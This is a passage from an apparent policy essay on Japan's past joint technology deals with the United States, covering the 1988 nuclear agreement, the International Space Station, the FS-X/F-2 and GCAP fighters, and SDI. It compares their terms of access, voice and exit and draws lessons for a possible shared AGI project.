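Japan also needed US permission for each shipment of used fuel to Britain or France for reprocessing. According to Endo, power companies had to explain every shipment on an American form. Approval took at least two or three months, sometimes more than six, and was not guaranteed. Japan wanted rules that would let it plan years ahead.

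After 16 rounds of talks, which began in 1982, Japan obtained advance US consent to reprocess fuel at listed plants in Japan, and to send fuel to Britain and France and bring the plutonium back. The consent could also cover Japanese plants that did not yet exist. The nuclear agreement containing these terms was concluded in November 1987 and took effect in July 1988. Sweden, Norway and Finland had received advance consent only to send fuel abroad, and still needed US approval before bringing any plutonium home.

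Japan accepted more rules in exchange for predictability. The new agreement applied the stricter standards of a 1978 American law, as Reagan told Congress in a message published by the Reagan Library (1987). It gave the United States rights over the storage of plutonium and required physical protection against theft.

Japan's access to other suppliers probably helped its case too. It had bought its reprocessing technology from France and was buying some enriched uranium in Europe, so American control would gradually have weakened. But more than 80 per cent of Japan's plutonium was still under US control, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, which opposed giving up that control.

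Several provisions made the consent hard to withdraw. The *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America*, published by NTI, set an initial term of 30 years. During that time, either government could end the agreement only for serious reasons, such as a breach or a nuclear explosion, and only after consulting the other and considering the economic effects. A government that demanded the return of material had to pay the market price for it. The governments also agreed not to use the controls to gain a commercial advantage or interfere with each other's nuclear policy.

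A separate implementing agreement let either government suspend the advance consent in exceptional cases, such as a sharp rise in the risk of nuclear proliferation. This was a much higher standard than Lutnick had to meet in 2026, when he could stop access to an AI model by sending a private letter to one company.

Many members of Congress thought Reagan had conceded too much. GAO's legal opinion *B-230201, Feb 29, 1988* (1988) concluded that the advance consent did not meet the requirements of US law and would leave the United States with "no effective control" over reprocessing in Japan. It recommended a quicker procedure for approving individual requests instead. Majorities of both foreign affairs committees had challenged the agreement, but Japan got the advance consent because Reagan supported it and the Senate voted down an attempt to block it.

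Since 2018 the agreement has continued without a fixed term, and either government can end it on six months' notice (The Japan Times, 2018). A guarantee can therefore weaken once its fixed term ends, even if neither side breaks it. Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, said at the time that the country must reduce its large stock of plutonium (The Washington Times, 2018).

Even if the agreement ended, the US restrictions would still apply to material Japan had received under it. An AGI agreement could attach similar conditions to a copy of a model, so Japan might keep the model after leaving but still need permission to change or share it.

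### The International Space Station

The space station is the clearest example of Japan exchanging hardware for a fixed share. Japan joined the American project in 1988, and the partners signed a new agreement in 1998 after bringing in Russia. Japan contributed the Kibo laboratory, which American space shuttles delivered in parts in 2008 and 2009.

Under the International Space Station agreements, Japan keeps 51 per cent of the experiment space in its Kibo laboratory, while NASA gets 46.7 per cent and Canada 2.3 per cent. Outside the Russian part of the station, Japan receives 12.8 per cent of shared resources such as electricity and astronauts' working time. If astronauts spent 70 hours a week on research, Japan would get about nine of them. Its share of astronaut time also entitles Japan to regular places for its own astronauts.

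In return, Japan owes the same 12.8 per cent of the station's common operating costs. It covers most of this by delivering cargo, which lets it spend the money on Japanese rockets and spacecraft. Its first model of cargo ship flew nine times between 2009 and 2020, and a new model first flew in October 2025. Japan could make a similar exchange for AI, supplying chip materials or running a data centre in return for a set amount of computing time.

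Japan owns the Kibo laboratory on the International Space Station and has legal jurisdiction over it, but Kibo depends on the rest of the station for power and life support. The United States leads the programme. The partners' main coordinating board tries to reach consensus, and if it fails, its American chair can decide. A partner can leave on a year's notice, but Japan could not take its laboratory home, so its formal right to leave has little practical value.

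In June 1993 the US House of Representatives rejected, by one vote, an attempt to cancel the space station. The Clinton administration had already ordered a cheaper design, and Japan had to adapt to changes it had not requested. But the agreed shares have since lasted through several changes of president. The partners need one another's equipment to keep the station working, which protects Japan better than its place on the board. The two countries made a similar exchange in April 2024, when the United States promised to take two Japanese astronauts to the surface of the Moon and Japan promised to supply a pressurised rover.

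### The fighter with Britain and Italy

Japan rejected Lockheed Martin's proposal to replace the F-2 with an aircraft that combined features of two existing American fighters. In 2020 it chose Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to lead the project, with Lockheed in a supporting role. In December 2022 it instead merged its plans with those of Britain and Italy to form the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP).

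The talks with Washington broke down because American limits on sharing technology were incompatible with Japan's insistence on managing the project independently, according to a report from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. The Japanese defence ministry's requirements had included freedom to modify the aircraft, room for future upgrades and a role for Japanese industry.

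Air forces keep fighters for decades, so they need to be free to add new missiles, adjust the radar and update the aircraft's data on enemy equipment. If the manufacturer withholds the software's source code, the air force has to request each change, then wait and pay for it. Japan could avoid much of this with the F-2 because its own engineers had written important parts of the software. AI models need changes far more often than fighters do, so a user who can't retrain a model may depend even more on its supplier.

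Japan gained an equal place in GCAP. A treaty signed in December 2023 created a joint government agency with headquarters in Britain and a Japanese official as its first chief executive. Companies from Japan, Britain and Italy each own a third of Edgewing, the joint venture that will design the aircraft. In March 2024 the Japanese cabinet relaxed its arms-export policy to allow export sales of the aircraft, a concession to Britain and Italy, which wanted the sales to help cover the cost.

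By 2026 the partners had set up the agency and the joint venture, but they were not aiming to put the aircraft into service until 2035, when Japan expects to start retiring its F-2s. Money was the main problem. Italy had raised its estimate of its own development costs to about €18.6 billion, roughly three times the 2021 figure. Early in the year, a delay to Britain's defence investment plan was holding up a long-term contract. Japan has avoided the need for American permission, but it now depends on the British and Italian governments to pay on time.

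The refusal was much less risky than it might appear, because Washington publicly supported Japan's choice and Japan continued to buy American F-35 fighters. Japan also had partners with comparable skills and a similar timetable, which it lacks at the AI frontier.

### Comparing the terms

| Project | Contribution | Access | Share of the work | Voice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI | Company expertise and political support | Some use of results, under secret rules | No guaranteed amount | Consultation on request | Six months' notice |
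| FS-X/F-2 | All development money, Japanese technology | F-16 design data, but not the flight-control software | About 60%, with Japan leading | Final say on design, schedule and cost | Japan could stop paying |
| Nuclear agreement | Stricter safeguards and controls | Fuel, with advance consent to reprocess it | Japan runs its own plants | Consultation, and arbitration if both agree | Six months' notice since 2018, but controls continue |
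| Space station | A laboratory and cargo flights | 51% of Kibo, 12.8% of shared resources | Japan builds and runs its own parts | A seat on the board, with an American chair who can decide | A year's notice, leaving the laboratory behind |
| GCAP | Money, technology and export approval | Full use, with freedom to modify | One of three equal industrial partners | Joint decisions by three governments | Costly, since each partner relies on the others |

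In its joint projects with Japan, the United States was much more willing to share a product than the knowledge needed to make it. It supplied the F-16 design without its most sensitive software, and the nuclear agreement excluded enrichment and reprocessing technology. Japan accepted these limits but wrote its own flight control software and bought reprocessing technology from France. Because Japan has accepted such limits before, an American refusal to share AI training methods would probably not be enough to keep it out of a joint project.

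Japan also worked hard for rules that let it plan ahead. It spent years replacing case-by-case permission for nuclear fuel, and its share of the space station does not depend on annual approval. Freedom to modify a fighter also helps it plan, because the air force does not have to ask before each change. The SDI agreement was looser, but no essential Japanese service depended on it.

Japan seems to have cared less about having a vote. It accepted consultation on SDI and nuclear fuel, and an American chair with final authority on the space station. It had real authority over the FS-X, where it paid for development, and over GCAP, where its partners needed its money and technology. Japan apparently expects its say in a project to match what it pays and what it could do alone. These are also the terms the United States was most willing to grant, so we can't tell from the record whether Japan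 would have liked a greater say.

Japan also paid close attention to how the United States treated other allies. It joined SDI only after Britain and West Germany had, and the comparison with European countries helped it in the dispute over Tokai. Katayama's 2026 request for treatment on a "most-favored basis" fits this pattern. If Britain received better access to an American AGI project than Japan did, the Japanese government would probably find the difference hard to defend at home, even if its own access was good.

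### Why AGI might be different

Japan had five years to negotiate the nuclear agreement and about as long to write its flight-control software, but American AI laboratories now replace their best models within months. If Japan waited two years to see what Britain did, as it had with SDI, a joint AI project might no longer need new members. Japan would also have much less time to develop whatever Washington withheld.

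The earlier projects were also easier to divide than an AI model, because one country could build a wing or a laboratory and another could attach it. It would be hard to give Japan a fixed share of a model, such as 12.8 per cent. The partners could still divide computing time, testing and the operation of data centres, but Japan's researchers would learn less from that work than its engineers learned from designing most of a fighter.

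AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear fuel or aircraft. The nuclear agreement lets the United States demand its material back, and inspectors can measure what remains. The United States could not be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights, which gives it another reason to keep them in American data centres.

None of the five projects was likely to decide which country led the world. If AGI could, the United States would guard it more closely than any fighter software. Japan would also have more to lose by staying out, so it might accept terms it had previously refused. The GCAP decision is a weak guide to what Japan would do about AGI, because Japan can tolerate a slightly worse fighter for the sake of independence but might not tolerate a much weaker AI.

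In the late 1980s, many Americans saw Japan as a technological rival that might overtake them, and its plan to build a fighter alone was credible. Japan has no comparable AI programme today, so it may not be able to win as large a share of the work in a joint AI project as it did in the FS-X.

These five cases are well known and left public records, and every one ended with Japan joining something. They leave out offers that Tokyo quietly declined or that Washington decided not to make, so they are poor evidence of how often Japan joins foreign projects. They are better evidence of what Japan asks for once it is negotiating, especially where it made the same request about things as different as nuclear fuel and fighter software.
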